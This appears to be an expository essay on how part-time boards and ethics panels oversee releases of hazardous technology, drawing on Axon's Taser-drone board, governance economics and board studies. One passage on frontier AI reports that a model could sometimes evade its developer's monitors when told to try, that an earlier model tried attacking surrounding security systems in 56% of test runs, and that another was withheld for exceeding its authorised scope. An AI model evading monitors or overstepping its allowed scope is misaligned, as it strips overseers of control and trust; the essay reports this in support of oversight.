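# How well part-time boards oversee decisions to release high-risk technology

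## What part-time reviewers are asked to do, and how to tell whether it works

Organisations that make hazardous products often ask outsiders to examine a product before its release. A part-time reviewer helps approve or stop a release but does not work full time for the organisation that made the product. Reviewers may sit on the company's board of directors, an ethics panel or a scientific committee. They have other jobs, and the review takes them a few days or weeks a year. Usually, engineers test the product, managers read the results and recommend a course, and staff make the case in documents and presentations (the briefing). The reviewers then meet, and someone decides whether the product goes out and on what terms (the release decision).

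### A Taser on a drone

Axon Enterprise makes Taser stun weapons and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI Ethics Board of a dozen academics, attorneys, activists and former law enforcement officials, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Staff of the Policing Project, a group at New York University School of Law, ran the meetings and helped with the research, according to the group's *Axon AI ethics Board*.

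One of the plans Axon brought to this board was Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. It was still a concept, and Axon wanted to try it in a small pilot study, so the reviewers had to judge the proposed trial. Officers in the pilot would use the drone only where it might keep them from having to fire a gun. The Record reports that the board spent more than a year on the plan.

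The members first wrote the safeguards they would want around any such weapon, then asked whether a pilot should go ahead even with those safeguards in place. The Policing Project lists some of them: no drone that fires on its own, an attempt at de-escalation before any use, and approval from a legislature before a police agency could adopt the weapon. The board also commissioned a review of research on whether Tasers raise or lower police use of force, which found mixed evidence. In May 2022 the members voted eight to four against the pilot. The majority took into account Axon's willingness to accept real safeguards, but doubted that every police agency would enforce them.

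On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was starting development of a Taser drone for schools. According to Fortune (2022), the drones would sit in ceiling modules that look like smoke detectors, and a trained pilot would fly them remotely once a teacher pressed a panic button. The board had never evaluated this use. Four days after the announcement, nine of its twelve members resigned. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had pleaded with the company to pull back before the announcement, and that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

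Axon then paused the project, as Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reported. The resignations came between the announcement and the pause and probably mattered, but the timing alone cannot distinguish their effect from that of wider public criticism. Axon later bought a maker of military drones, The Markup found, so the pause did not end its interest in drones.

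### Who the reviewers are and what they can do

Axon's reviewers sat on a panel outside the company's legal structure, but many other part-time reviewers are company directors. An outside director, or non-executive director, is a board member who is not a company executive. An independent director is an outside director with no business or family tie to the company that could sway their judgement.

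The term "independent" is used in different ways, and directors given that label may not be independent in practice. A recent change to South Korea's Commercial Act renamed all outside directors "independent directors", but managers still heavily influence who gets nominated, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates* (June 2026).

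Economists who model organisations also distinguish formal authority, the right on paper to make or block a decision, from real authority, which is actual influence over the decision and depends on who holds the information. The Axon AI Ethics Board had no formal authority over products. It wrote in its first report that its purpose was to guide and advise, "not to formally approve particular products". It may still have had some real authority. The members who resigned said their advice had kept facial recognition out of Axon's products and led to the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media, but nobody can observe what Axon would have done without them.

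Formal authority comes in several grades, and four powers are worth keeping apart.

The power to advise lets reviewers state a view that management may ignore. Axon's board had this and little else.

Part-time reviewers who have the power to ask for information can demand documents, test results or new tests instead of relying on the briefing. For example, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can require reports from the company's leaders. This provision appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper that scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies.

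Reviewers with the power to delay can hold a release until they are satisfied. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single government-backed AI programme, would let any worried member of staff trigger a first halt, but a longer one would need more senior approval. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present a board with a safety case, an argument with clear evidence that continuing would not pose intolerable risks.

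Whether part-time review works depends on whether the reviewers have the power to refuse a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that under the policy of Naver, a Korean technology company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision.

A committee that can refuse a release does not necessarily have the other powers. If it cannot demand the test data, it must rely on management's account and may never learn that it has a reason to refuse. A panel with full access but no veto can at least make an informed objection, in public if its terms allow.

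### Four conditions

Whether the powers amount to anything depends on the circumstances in which reviewers use them. The evidence on directors, medical committees and AI companies bears on four conditions:

- Time: reviewers need enough hours to read, question and think. This fails when a long briefing arrives shortly before a short meeting.
- Information: they need the facts that would change the decision. This fails when managers choose what goes into the briefing and leave out the awkward test result, or the intended use.
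- Power: they need some means of altering what happens. This fails when management can go ahead regardless, or can rearrange the project so that no review applies.
- Accountability: they need to answer for their judgement to someone who can act on it, such as a court, a regulator or the shareholders. This fails when a careless approval costs the reviewer nothing.

Axon's board had plenty of time, with more than a year to review a single proposal. It had good information for judging the police pilot but knew almost nothing useful about the school plan, because the company had not submitted it for evaluation. The board had little power, and resigning was the strongest action its members had left.

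People most easily forget the condition of accountability, since it concerns the reviewers rather than the managers. An expert interviewed by The Asia Business Daily argued that audit committees have taken hold in Korean companies because directors face clear and significant liability for accounting fraud, while nomination and pay committees have not, because their decisions have no immediate consequences. This is one person's explanation, but it is plausible. Liability need not be equal for everyone. Under Korean law, outside directors generally have the same duties as executives, with a slightly lighter duty of care in monitoring, according to *Directors' Duties and Liabilities in Corporate Control and Restructuring Transactions*.

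Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) proposed a similar list for individual directors in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring*. They argued that a director is much more likely to monitor a domain such as finance well when he or she combines independence, expertise in that domain, bandwidth and motivation. Bandwidth corresponds to time, and motivation overlaps with accountability. Because the model describes only the individual, information and power need separate attention, since even an expert, energetic director can sit on a committee that nobody has to brief or obey.

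### Why counting refusals settles little

The number of refusals is the obvious test of a review board, but it does not show on its own whether the board is effective. A board that has approved every release for ten years may have been passive. Managers may also have dropped their worst proposals, or never written them up, because they expected a refusal. Or the reviewers may have privately obtained changes that made the releases acceptable before the vote.

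The Korean survey shows how hard it is to choose between these readings. The Asia Business Daily reviewed 2,929 agenda items at 100 companies belonging to the largest conglomerates. Eight items, less than 0.3%, were rejected or deferred because directors opposed them or withheld votes, and in most of those cases the inside directors or controlling shareholders had already agreed with the outside directors. Another nine items passed after outside directors secured modifications. Including those, outside directors visibly influenced only about 0.6% of the items.

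The newspaper interprets this as rubber-stamping, and it may well be right. But an outside director told the newspaper that companies often avoid submitting items likely to fail. The directors are doing their job without voting if managers then abandon those ideas, but they are failing if managers pursue them by a route that avoids the board. The percentages are the same either way. They would also be high at a vigilant board, since any board handles a good deal of routine business.

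Telling whether reviewers deter bad proposals or are merely passive requires a comparison with similar decisions that faced no review. Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016) made this comparison for British takeovers in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* At the time, a listed British company needed its shareholders' approval to buy another business if the purchase exceeded 25% of the buyer's size on any of several tests. These tests compared the two businesses' assets, capital and profits, and compared the price offered with the buyer's market value. Below 25% on every test, the board could decide alone. Of the 1,264 acquisitions in the sample, announced between 1992 and 2010, 383 required a vote, and shareholders approved every deal that reached a meeting.

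Share prices suggest that the vote helped shareholders, although counting refusals would show no benefit. When companies announced deals that needed a vote, their shareholders gained $13.6 billion in total, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Shareholders of companies whose deals needed no vote lost $3 billion. Larger deals might differ from smaller ones in many ways, so Becht and colleagues also compared purchases just above the 25% line with those just below it, where the side a company falls on is close to chance. Deals that needed a vote still did better, by about 3% of the buyer's share value in one such comparison.

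They then looked for signs of evasion. If chief executives had trimmed deals to escape the vote, deals would have bunched just under 25%, and if they had abandoned deals once a vote became unavoidable, there would have been a gap just above. Neither pattern appeared, but prices do seem to have changed. Buyers facing a vote paid smaller premiums for listed companies, and 14 of their 20 withdrawn deals went to a rival bidder that faced no such vote. Shareholders never have to reject anything, because a chief executive who knows they will reject an excessive price does not offer one.

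This may not fully carry over to dangerous products. The shareholders were voting on their own money, and the stock market priced each deal within days. A reviewer of a drone or an AI model has neither advantage. The British rule was also hard to avoid, which matters a great deal because a review that managers can easily avoid is unlikely to deter them. In 2010, for example, the American food company Kraft at first needed a shareholder vote under New York Stock Exchange rules to issue new shares for its bid for Cadbury. After Warren Buffett, Kraft's largest shareholder, objected to the price, Kraft changed the financing so that no vote was necessary.

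The British study supplies a standard of evidence. The best evidence compares outcomes with those of similar cases that had no review, but such comparisons are rare. Without them, one can look for conditions that changed between management's first proposal and the final release, delays that reviewers seem to have caused, and requests for data that management had not offered, like the research review that Axon's board commissioned. Each of these signs can mislead. Managers who expect to bargain may include a bad term so they can concede it, and a delay may have had another cause. The signs are still more informative than the vote. Axon's board voted eight to four to refuse, and within weeks the company announced something more ambitious.

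### Why outside approval is proposed for AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They release these models to the public and to businesses, sometimes restricting the riskiest abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in the right conditions, Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

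The steps before that release followed the usual order. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Managers delayed parts of the work, strengthened the protections, judged the remaining risk low enough, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

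The case for outside approval starts with the fact that the company designs the tests, runs many of them, interprets the results, and earns the revenue if the release is approved. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) identifies deployment as a decisive moment for accidents and misuse, and says an outside board's value depends on its expertise, its resources and whether its decisions are binding. In 2025, nine of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 10% or less for board-level oversight, and at most of them the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead.

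Companies sometimes decide on their own not to release a model. In late September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as the company's head of safety systems explained in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. Counting unreleased models can also overstate how often part-time reviewers refuse a release, since a model can stay unreleased without their involvement.

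## What formal models predict when managers know more than the board

The managers who propose a release usually know far more about the product than the part-time reviewers who must approve it. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with company boards in mind. They make assumptions about what each side wants and can find out, then work out what each would sensibly do. The results are only as reliable as those assumptions, some of which fit a board considering an acquisition better than a panel reviewing a dangerous product.

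### Separating the proposal from the approval

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided a decision into four steps: proposing a course of action (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring how well the people in charge performed and rewarding them accordingly (monitoring). They grouped initiation and implementation as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control.

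The owner of a small workshop can safely both manage and control its decisions, because she loses her own money if she chooses badly. Managers of a large company mostly risk other people's money, so they may choose what suits them rather than the shareholders. Fama and Jensen argued that such organisations do better when different people manage and control decisions, and that this is why companies, non-profits and mutual funds all have some kind of board at the top. The board hires, fires and pays the top managers, and ratifies and monitors their important decisions.

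In this scheme, part-time review of a release is often only ratification. A panel that votes on a product but has no say over its managers' pay or jobs holds only half of decision control, so it has little power to punish managers who mislead it.

Much of the knowledge that matters in a large organisation is detailed and hard to pass on, so Fama and Jensen expected a good board to include several of the company's top managers, who could report on one another's proposals and performance. The board would also ask lower-level managers about their superiors. Managers on the board could not be dismissed without its consent, which would protect them from reprisals. Outside directors would arbitrate when the insiders disagreed. A panel of outsiders that hears from a single manager may be more independent than such a board, but it has only that manager's account to rely on.

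Fama and Jensen argued that outside directors monitor managers to protect their own reputations. Most of these directors run other organisations, and their careers there are worth much more to them than the director's fee. Their reputations suffer if control breaks down so badly that another company launches a takeover. But that penalty depends on investors noticing the failure, so a product that harms strangers without hurting the share price would not trigger it.

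### Why an uninformed board follows management

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how a board can have the right to decide but make few decisions itself. Its model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects. One of its examples is a board and its management.

Several projects look identical at the outset. At least one would be very bad for the board and at least one for the managers, so neither side wants to choose without more information. Doing nothing is worth zero to both. Both sides then investigate, and the board has probability E of learning what every project is worth, while management has probability e. Each side can raise its probability by working harder, at a cost.

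A board that knows the facts picks the project it likes best, whatever management recommends. If only management knows the facts, it recommends its own favourite, and the board accepts because the two sides' interests partly overlap, which makes the recommendation worth something on average. Refusing everything would give the board zero, and choosing a project at random would risk a disaster. If neither side learns anything, no project goes ahead.

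Write B for the value to the board of its favourite project, and α for the share of that value it can expect from management's favourite. Before the cost of its own effort, the board's expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The first term covers the cases in which the board has real authority, and the rest covers those in which management has it.

Suppose the board learns the facts about one proposal in five, management learns them nine times in ten, and the two sides favour the same project 60% of the time. The board then overrules management in about 7% of cases (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4). In another 29% (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4), it approves a project that it would have replaced if it had known what management knew. An observer would see the board nearly always agree with management, even though every director is behaving sensibly.

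Several features of part-time work lower E. A board responsible for many activities has less attention for each. When several people share the benefit of checking, each may leave it to the others. Urgency also lowers E. If a product will soon be obsolete, every week of investigation loses sales, and the board may do best with a quick look or none. Aghion and Tirole remark in a footnote that directors who wait for the documents before they get involved usually have to approve. They also suggest, without a formal proof, that a manager has a reason to submit a project late if the board would dislike it. A board that understands this should give late proposals extra attention.

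The board follows management only because even a project it would not have chosen is assumed to be at least as good for it as no project. That assumption is often false for hazardous products. Aghion and Tirole also consider the case where one of the candidate projects would do the board real harm and management's evidence is "hard", meaning that the board can check it immediately, without effort or expense. An uninformed board can then refuse everything until management proves that its proposal is not the harmful one. A manager with an acceptable project can supply the proof, so the board can use its veto to get information without doing its own research. The proposal for a government-backed AI programme applies the same principle by requiring a technical team to present a safety case before training resumes.

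Evidence about safety is seldom that easy to check. Reviewers can confirm that a product passed a test without knowing whether it was the right test. If they have only management's word, they must decide based on how likely the product is to be dangerous. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 10 if the product is sound and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. Approval makes sense only if the chance of danger is below about 1%. But a reviewer who is not accountable for harm to outsiders may count only the company's own loss, say 20, and would then approve if the chance of danger were anything up to one in three. Making reviewers accountable for that harm can therefore change their decision even if they receive the same information.

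In this model, closer scrutiny can lead management to investigate less, because management gains less from investigating when the board overrules it more often. This applies when nobody knows at the outset which choice is best, but not to conduct that everyone already recognises as wrong, such as embezzlement, where more checking improves behaviour. Hiding a failed safety test is also plainly wrong, so reviewers can check test reports strictly without discouraging engineers from looking for better designs.

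### Why managers may tell a tougher board less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager sometimes withholds knowledge that would help the board investigate, because an informed board might overrule him. The model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) centres on this choice.

In one formal model, the chief executive values control for its own sake and prefers somewhat different projects from the shareholders. The board advises him, which he likes because advice improves the project and leaves the decision with him. It also monitors him, which here means imposing the project that the board prefers. It does both better when it understands the company's situation, which it learns largely from him. Directors have time to investigate only one set of possible projects, so if they don't know which set matters, their research is useless.

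The shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns which set of projects matters and decides whether to tell the directors. The directors investigate and choose how hard to press for control. If they win it, they pick the project. Otherwise, they give advice and he picks it. Directors who are more independent press harder because they lose less by opposing him. Better-informed directors also press harder, because they have more to gain from choosing the project themselves.

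He tells them what he knows if

V₀ − V₁ + I × V₁ × (V₁ − b) ≥ 0.

V₀ is the manager's uncertainty about the right project when he gets no useful advice, and V₁ is the smaller uncertainty that remains after good advice, so an informed adviser gains him V₀ − V₁. I is the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and b is the value he places on control. I × V₁ is the extra probability that the board takes the decision from him once it is informed. If it does, he gains V₁, because an informed board removes the remaining uncertainty, but he loses b. When he values control highly, the loss exceeds the gain and the expected net loss grows with I, so above a certain level of independence he stops sharing information with the board.

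In some cases, shareholders may do better with a friendlier board because the chief executive tells it more. In other cases, they do better with a fully independent board, even though the chief executive tells it nothing.

The result weakens or disappears under several conditions. A chief executive who cares little about control always shares information with the board. A board with its own source of information suffers less when the chief executive withholds it, so fewer companies would benefit from a friendly board. Outside sources may be indispensable for detecting wrongdoing, at least. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, doubt that boards can detect it directly and think that at best they rely on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press.

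Compulsory disclosure also helps, within limits. Adams and Ferreira explain why a board may not be able to punish a chief executive for silence. Directors with little time may not know what to ask for, and the chief executive may have nothing to tell, so a penalty could punish someone who knows nothing as well as someone who is hiding something. By that reasoning, a duty to disclose should work best for records that reviewers know exist, such as the results of a test that company policy requires. Adams and Ferreira expected the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their accounts, to narrow the gap in knowledge between managers and boards. They warned that making boards more independent would not be enough without better access to information.

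Some countries divide the two jobs between separate boards, as Germany does with its management board and supervisory board. In the model, if one board only advises and the other only monitors, the chief executive confides in the advisers but tells the supervisors nothing unless he cares little about control. Making the supervisors more independent then does not reduce the information they get from him, since he was not giving them any. A release panel that only approves or refuses, and gives no advice, is in much the same position, so it can be fully independent but needs its own right to the facts.

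Axon's ethics board does not fit the model well. It had almost no power to stop the company, so management should have had little reason to keep the school drone from it. Perhaps management wanted to avoid a public objection. How much managers tell their boards is hard to observe, as Adams and Ferreira acknowledge, so studies of listed companies have to test the prediction indirectly.

### Directors who can lose their seats

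Even a well-informed director may keep quiet if management can remove board members. Warther (1998) models such a board in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, which Adams and Ferreira cite as one explanation of how passive boards arise.

If a director in that position objects and too few colleagues join her for the board to prevail, management stays in charge and can replace her. Suppose that, relative to staying silent, a successful objection is worth 1 to her and a failed one −3. She will speak only if she puts the chance of enough support above 75%. If every director privately has the same doubt about a release, but each hears no one else object and guesses that the chance is lower than that, the board will approve the release unanimously.

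A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers were satisfied. Dissent would be less risky if management could not remove reviewers. Collecting written opinions before the meeting might also help, because each reviewer would learn how many others share her doubts before anyone has to object alone.

The concern for reputation that Fama and Jensen relied on could make directors either more or less willing to challenge managers. A director known for catching bad decisions may be in demand at companies that want scrutiny. But Fama and Jensen also expected managers to nominate the outside directors in a well-run company, so a director who hopes for another nomination has a reason to seem agreeable.

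### Five reviewers and one flaw

Companies usually appoint several reviewers in the hope that some will notice what others miss. Jury theorems, which are theorems about the ability of groups to decide correctly (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021, *Jury Theorems*), give that hope a mathematical form. The earliest is the Marquis de Condorcet's, from 1785. *Jury Theorems* explains that it concerns a majority vote between two options and assumes that voters are competent, meaning each is right more than half the time, and independent, meaning their errors are unrelated. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

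Suppose a product has a serious flaw, and each of five reviewers has a 70% chance of spotting it if the briefing shows it. If the briefing does show it and the reviewers judge independently, there is an 83.7% chance that a majority will spot it, which is better than any one reviewer's chance. With nine reviewers, the majority's chance rises to 90.1%.

If the briefing shows the flaw only 60% of the time, and nobody can spot it otherwise, the majority of five catches it with probability 0.6 × 0.837, or 0.502. Nine reviewers reach 0.541, and adding more cannot raise the probability above 0.6, because they all miss whatever the briefing omits. The same limit applies to more skilful reviewers, so five who each spot a visible flaw 90% of the time reach only 0.595.

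*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a large group with correlated votes can still reach the right answer under a suitable voting rule if the average covariance between voters (a measure of how far they succeed and fail together) becomes small as the group grows. A shared briefing prevents this. In this example, the covariance between any two reviewers stays at about 0.12, however many others join them.

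The voting rule matters too. The table adds a false-alarm rate: each reviewer wrongly objects to a sound product 10% of the time.

| Objections needed to block | Flaw caught, full briefing | Flaw caught, partial briefing | Sound product blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.837 | 0.502 | 0.9% |
| Two of five | 0.969 | 0.582 | 8% |
| One of five | 0.998 | 0.599 | 41% |

Letting any one reviewer block a release catches almost every flaw that the briefing shows, but it also stops 41% of sound products. If one product in ten has a flaw, nearly four in five blocked products would be sound, even with a full briefing. Few companies would accept that error rate for a final refusal, but they might accept it for a short delay that could be extended only with a second objection. Requiring two objections to block a release keeps most of the improvement in detection and stops far fewer sound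 products.

People who can block a decision may also do so strategically. *Deadlock on the Board* describes directors who refuse to replace a bad chief executive even though they all prefer the alternative. Some fear that colleagues biased towards the newcomer would later keep him in place, whoever else became available. Reviewers might similarly refuse a sensible limited release because they doubt they could ever reverse it.

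The example leaves out discussion. A reviewer who spots the flaw could persuade four who missed it, which would bring the majority's result closer to that of the one-objection rule. Colleagues could also talk a reviewer out of a false alarm. But discussion does not always work so well. *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2010) models directors who must make an effort to get their information across and may be reluctant to disagree with one another. Experiments can test how much discussion helps a voting board in practice.

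It also leaves out shared errors that don't come from the briefing. For example, reviewers with the same training may overlook the same things. In the extreme case, where all five see the flaw or all five miss it, they do no better than one reviewer under any of the three voting rules. Their chance of catching the flaw is then 0.7 with a full briefing and 0.42 with the partial one.

The 0.7 also might not hold as the panel grew, since each member might leave the careful reading to somebody else. Adams and colleagues note that theory cannot settle whether a larger board puts in more total effort. In one version of their formula, where extra work quickly becomes burdensome, five directors together do about 2.2 times as much as one director would alone. In another, where the burden grows slowly, the five do only a fifth as much as the lone director.

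Reviewers who ask for more information can exceed the ceiling. If their questions reveal the flaw in half the cases where the briefing omitted it, the flaw is visible 80% of the time, and a majority of the original five catches it with probability 0.670. This improves detection more than replacing all five with reviewers who spot 90% of visible flaws.

The example treats the quality of the briefing as fixed, but Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that managers could brief reviewers less well as reviewers gain power. A rule that lets any one reviewer block a release makes candour riskier for management. If managers responded by showing the flaw 50% of the time instead of 60%, five reviewers with individual vetoes would catch it with probability 0.499, slightly less often than a simple majority would with the fuller briefing.

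## What studies of listed companies find about time, information and expertise

Researchers who study the boards of listed companies use public filings to see who sits on each board and which other boards its members serve on. They match these records with profits, share prices, lawsuits and product recalls.

For a long time, studies did not show that independent directors make a company more valuable. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) found "no solid empirical evidence" that they do. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, had eleven independent directors on its board of fourteen.

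These studies are hard to interpret partly because companies choose their own boards. A company in trouble may appoint outside directors to reassure investors, and the data will then link outsiders to poor results even though the trouble came first. Outsiders may also help some companies and harm others, which would bring the average effect close to zero.

### Outsiders at companies that are hard to understand

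New American rules let researchers study board changes that companies had not chosen. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required a listed company's audit committee, which oversees its accounts, to consist entirely of independent directors. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also required most of the board to be independent. Many companies already met these rules, but the rest had to change their boards.

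Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, compared companies that met the audit committee rule in 2000 with those that fell short, over the period from 2000 to 2005. The paper's 2007 draft describes a sample of 2,897 companies, about 36% of which fell short. Falling short was associated with a rise of about 11 percentage points in the outsiders' share of the board over the next five years.

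Duchin and his co-authors also scored each company on how hard it was for an outsider to learn about it. The score was higher when fewer stock analysts followed the company, when those analysts disagreed more about its earnings, and when their forecasts were further from the actual earnings.

On average, adding outsiders had no significant effect on performance. The picture changed once the score came in. These are the published estimates, as Tung reports them, for a rise of ten percentage points in the independent directors' share of the board:

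| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies easiest to learn about | Quarter hardest to learn about |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3 points higher | 1.7 points lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the value of the assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8 points higher | 2.4 points lower |

Badly informed outside directors could make a board's decisions worse, rather than merely fail to improve them. A new outsider often takes the place of an insider who knew the business, and an outside majority that knows little can still insist on its own choice.

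If companies chose their directors with this in mind, those that are hard to learn about would have far fewer outsiders on their boards. Tung gives a difference of only 2.7% between the hardest and easiest quarters. In the 2007 draft, the companies that fell short of the rule in 2000 were no harder to learn about than the rest. So at least some of those companies probably kept outsiders off for another reason, such as the chief executive's comfort.

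The right-hand column of the table is the worrying one for anyone designing a review panel, because a new and hazardous product is about as hard for outsiders to learn about as anything a company makes. Tung gives two reasons to be careful with that reading. Analysts are a poor stand-in for directors, who can see internal reports and question staff, so a board may understand its company well even when investors can't. Managers also influence the score, since the accuracy of analysts' forecasts depends partly on how much guidance the company gives them.

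A more serious objection to the method is that it isolates the effect of board changes only if the companies that the new rules forced to change were otherwise similar to those that did not have to. Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, checked this for three prominent papers, including this one. When they compared only companies that had resembled each other before the rules arrived, falling short of the rules no longer predicted a significant change in the board, so there was no forced change whose effect could be estimated. They also found that in each paper the two groups had been on different paths before the rules, either in the outcomes themselves or in other important characteristics.

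Such differences could easily matter here because the five years included the collapse of technology shares, which may have affected companies with many insiders on their boards differently for reasons unrelated to their directors. Duchin and colleagues published comments on an earlier version of the critique in 2015, but the 2021 article still calls the method unusable in this case.

Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, note that studies of these rules generally find effects that vary with a company's size, complexity and growth opportunities. These findings provide limited corroboration, because Atanasov and Black say that the same problems affect other papers that rely on the same rule changes. The idea that outside directors need information that is easy to obtain in order to be useful remains plausible, and theory supports it. However,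 the figures in the table are weak evidence for it and are not a sound basis for predicting the effect of adding an outside director.

### Do managers disclose more to an outside board?

In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) found that companies tend to tell the public more when their boards are more independent. The models discussed earlier, by contrast, suggest that a chief executive may tell an independent board less.

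The researchers studied 1,849 companies around the time of the 2003 stock exchange rules. They worked out the smallest change to each board that would satisfy the rules, and used it to predict how far the proportion of independent directors would rise. Their main measure of secrecy was based on the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a company's shares. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that the other party knows more than they do, and researchers can estimate how much of it comes from that fear.

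Companies that had to change typically raised their share of independent directors by 18 percentage points, which reduced this part of the dealing gap by roughly 6%. Managers also issued earnings forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the companies. The effect on the dealing gap was larger where a company added independent directors than where it removed insiders, and larger where the audit committee had to become more independent at the same time.

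The improvement seems to have come partly before the boards changed and partly afterwards. Some managers may have disclosed more to recruit outsiders, who would hesitate to join a board that could not tell what was going on. New directors may then have demanded more information. Companies seem to become easier to understand when somebody they need asks for it. Tung mentions a similar case in India, where companies improved their accounts as foreign banks, which were potential lenders, entered the local market.

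One finding fits the theory of the secretive chief executive better. Armstrong and colleagues looked separately at companies whose managers were probably hard to remove, judging by how many shares insiders held and how many of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. After the boards of these companies gained outsiders, management's forecasts became less precise and somewhat less frequent. The other measures of transparency showed no such difference, so this is only weak evidence for the theory.

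All of these measure what the public learns. A company could publish better forecasts while telling its directors little about a product, or brief its directors fully while telling the market little. The study also relies on the same exchange rules that Atanasov and Black criticise. Still, it is evidence against any confident claim that board independence makes managers withhold information. It also complicates the work of Duchin and his co-authors, who treated how hard it is to learn about a company as fixed. If learning becomes easier when outsiders join the board, a company in the right-hand column need not stay there.

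Distance also makes it harder for directors to get information. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2012), in *Globalizing the Boardroom*, studied American companies' independent directors who lived abroad. Companies tended to make better acquisitions in these directors' home regions, so local knowledge had some value. But the directors had poor attendance records. Their companies were more likely to misreport their accounts intentionally, paid their chief executives more, and were no quicker to replace them when results were bad. Companies with foreign directors performed worse overall, especially when they did little business in the director's region. These companies chose to appoint directors from abroad, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of company that does so. The poor attendance is harder to dismiss, because directors who miss a meeting also miss the information management gives there.

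### Independent on paper

The exchanges' definition of independence mostly concerns money and family. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009), which Tung describes, looked for weaker connections between directors and chief executives at America's hundred largest companies from 1996 to 2005. It checked whether the two had attended the same university at about the same time, both served in the military, come from the same region, studied the same subject or worked in the same industry. A director who shared two or more of these with the chief executive counted as socially dependent.

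Boards with a majority of conventionally independent directors did not pay their chief executives less than other boards by a statistically significant amount. Boards on which most directors were both conventionally and socially independent paid them $3.3 million less on average, in a sample where average pay was $12.8 million. When most directors were socially dependent, the chief executive was also less likely to lose the job.

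Hwang and Kim found that the extra pay at companies with friendly boards was followed by worse results, which suggests weak supervision. If these companies had needed advice more than supervision, and had paid more because the chief executive's job was harder, better results should have followed. Tung's main reservation is that Hwang and Kim left out other sources of influence, such as whether directors owed their seats to the current chief executive, so the effects they attribute to shared backgrounds may have another cause.

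These ties are too common to ban. A panel reviewing an advanced technology will draw on a small group of specialists, many of whom will have studied the same subject as the managers and worked in the same industry. Excluding everyone with two shared experiences could leave nobody who understood the product. Tung doubts that any written definition could cover all the ties that matter, and suggests that judges may have to examine particular relationships after the event. A Delaware judge did this in a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, refusing to treat a committee of two Stanford professors as independent because several of the directors they were investigating had close ties to Stanford, including as donors.

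### Directors with several other boards

Companies do not publish how many hours each director spends reading, so researchers instead count the board seats each director holds. Many studies define a busy director as one with three or more.

In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, Fich and Shivdasani (2006) examined large American companies between 1989 and 1995. They called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable and had lower market values relative to their assets. Their chief executives' jobs also depended less on performance. In that respect, a busy board of independent directors was no different from one dominated by insiders.

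A company that appoints busy directors might be weak for other reasons, so Fich and Shivdasani also looked at share prices on the days when a board changed. A company's share price rose when busy outside directors left its board, and fell when one of its directors became busy by taking a seat elsewhere. These price changes are better evidence than a comparison of profits, though investors can also infer other things about a company from a director's departure.

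Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, had used 1995 data on a larger sample of American companies and reached a very different conclusion. They found no evidence that directors with several board seats avoided committee work, or that their companies faced more lawsuits for securities fraud. They saw no case for limiting how many seats one person may hold.

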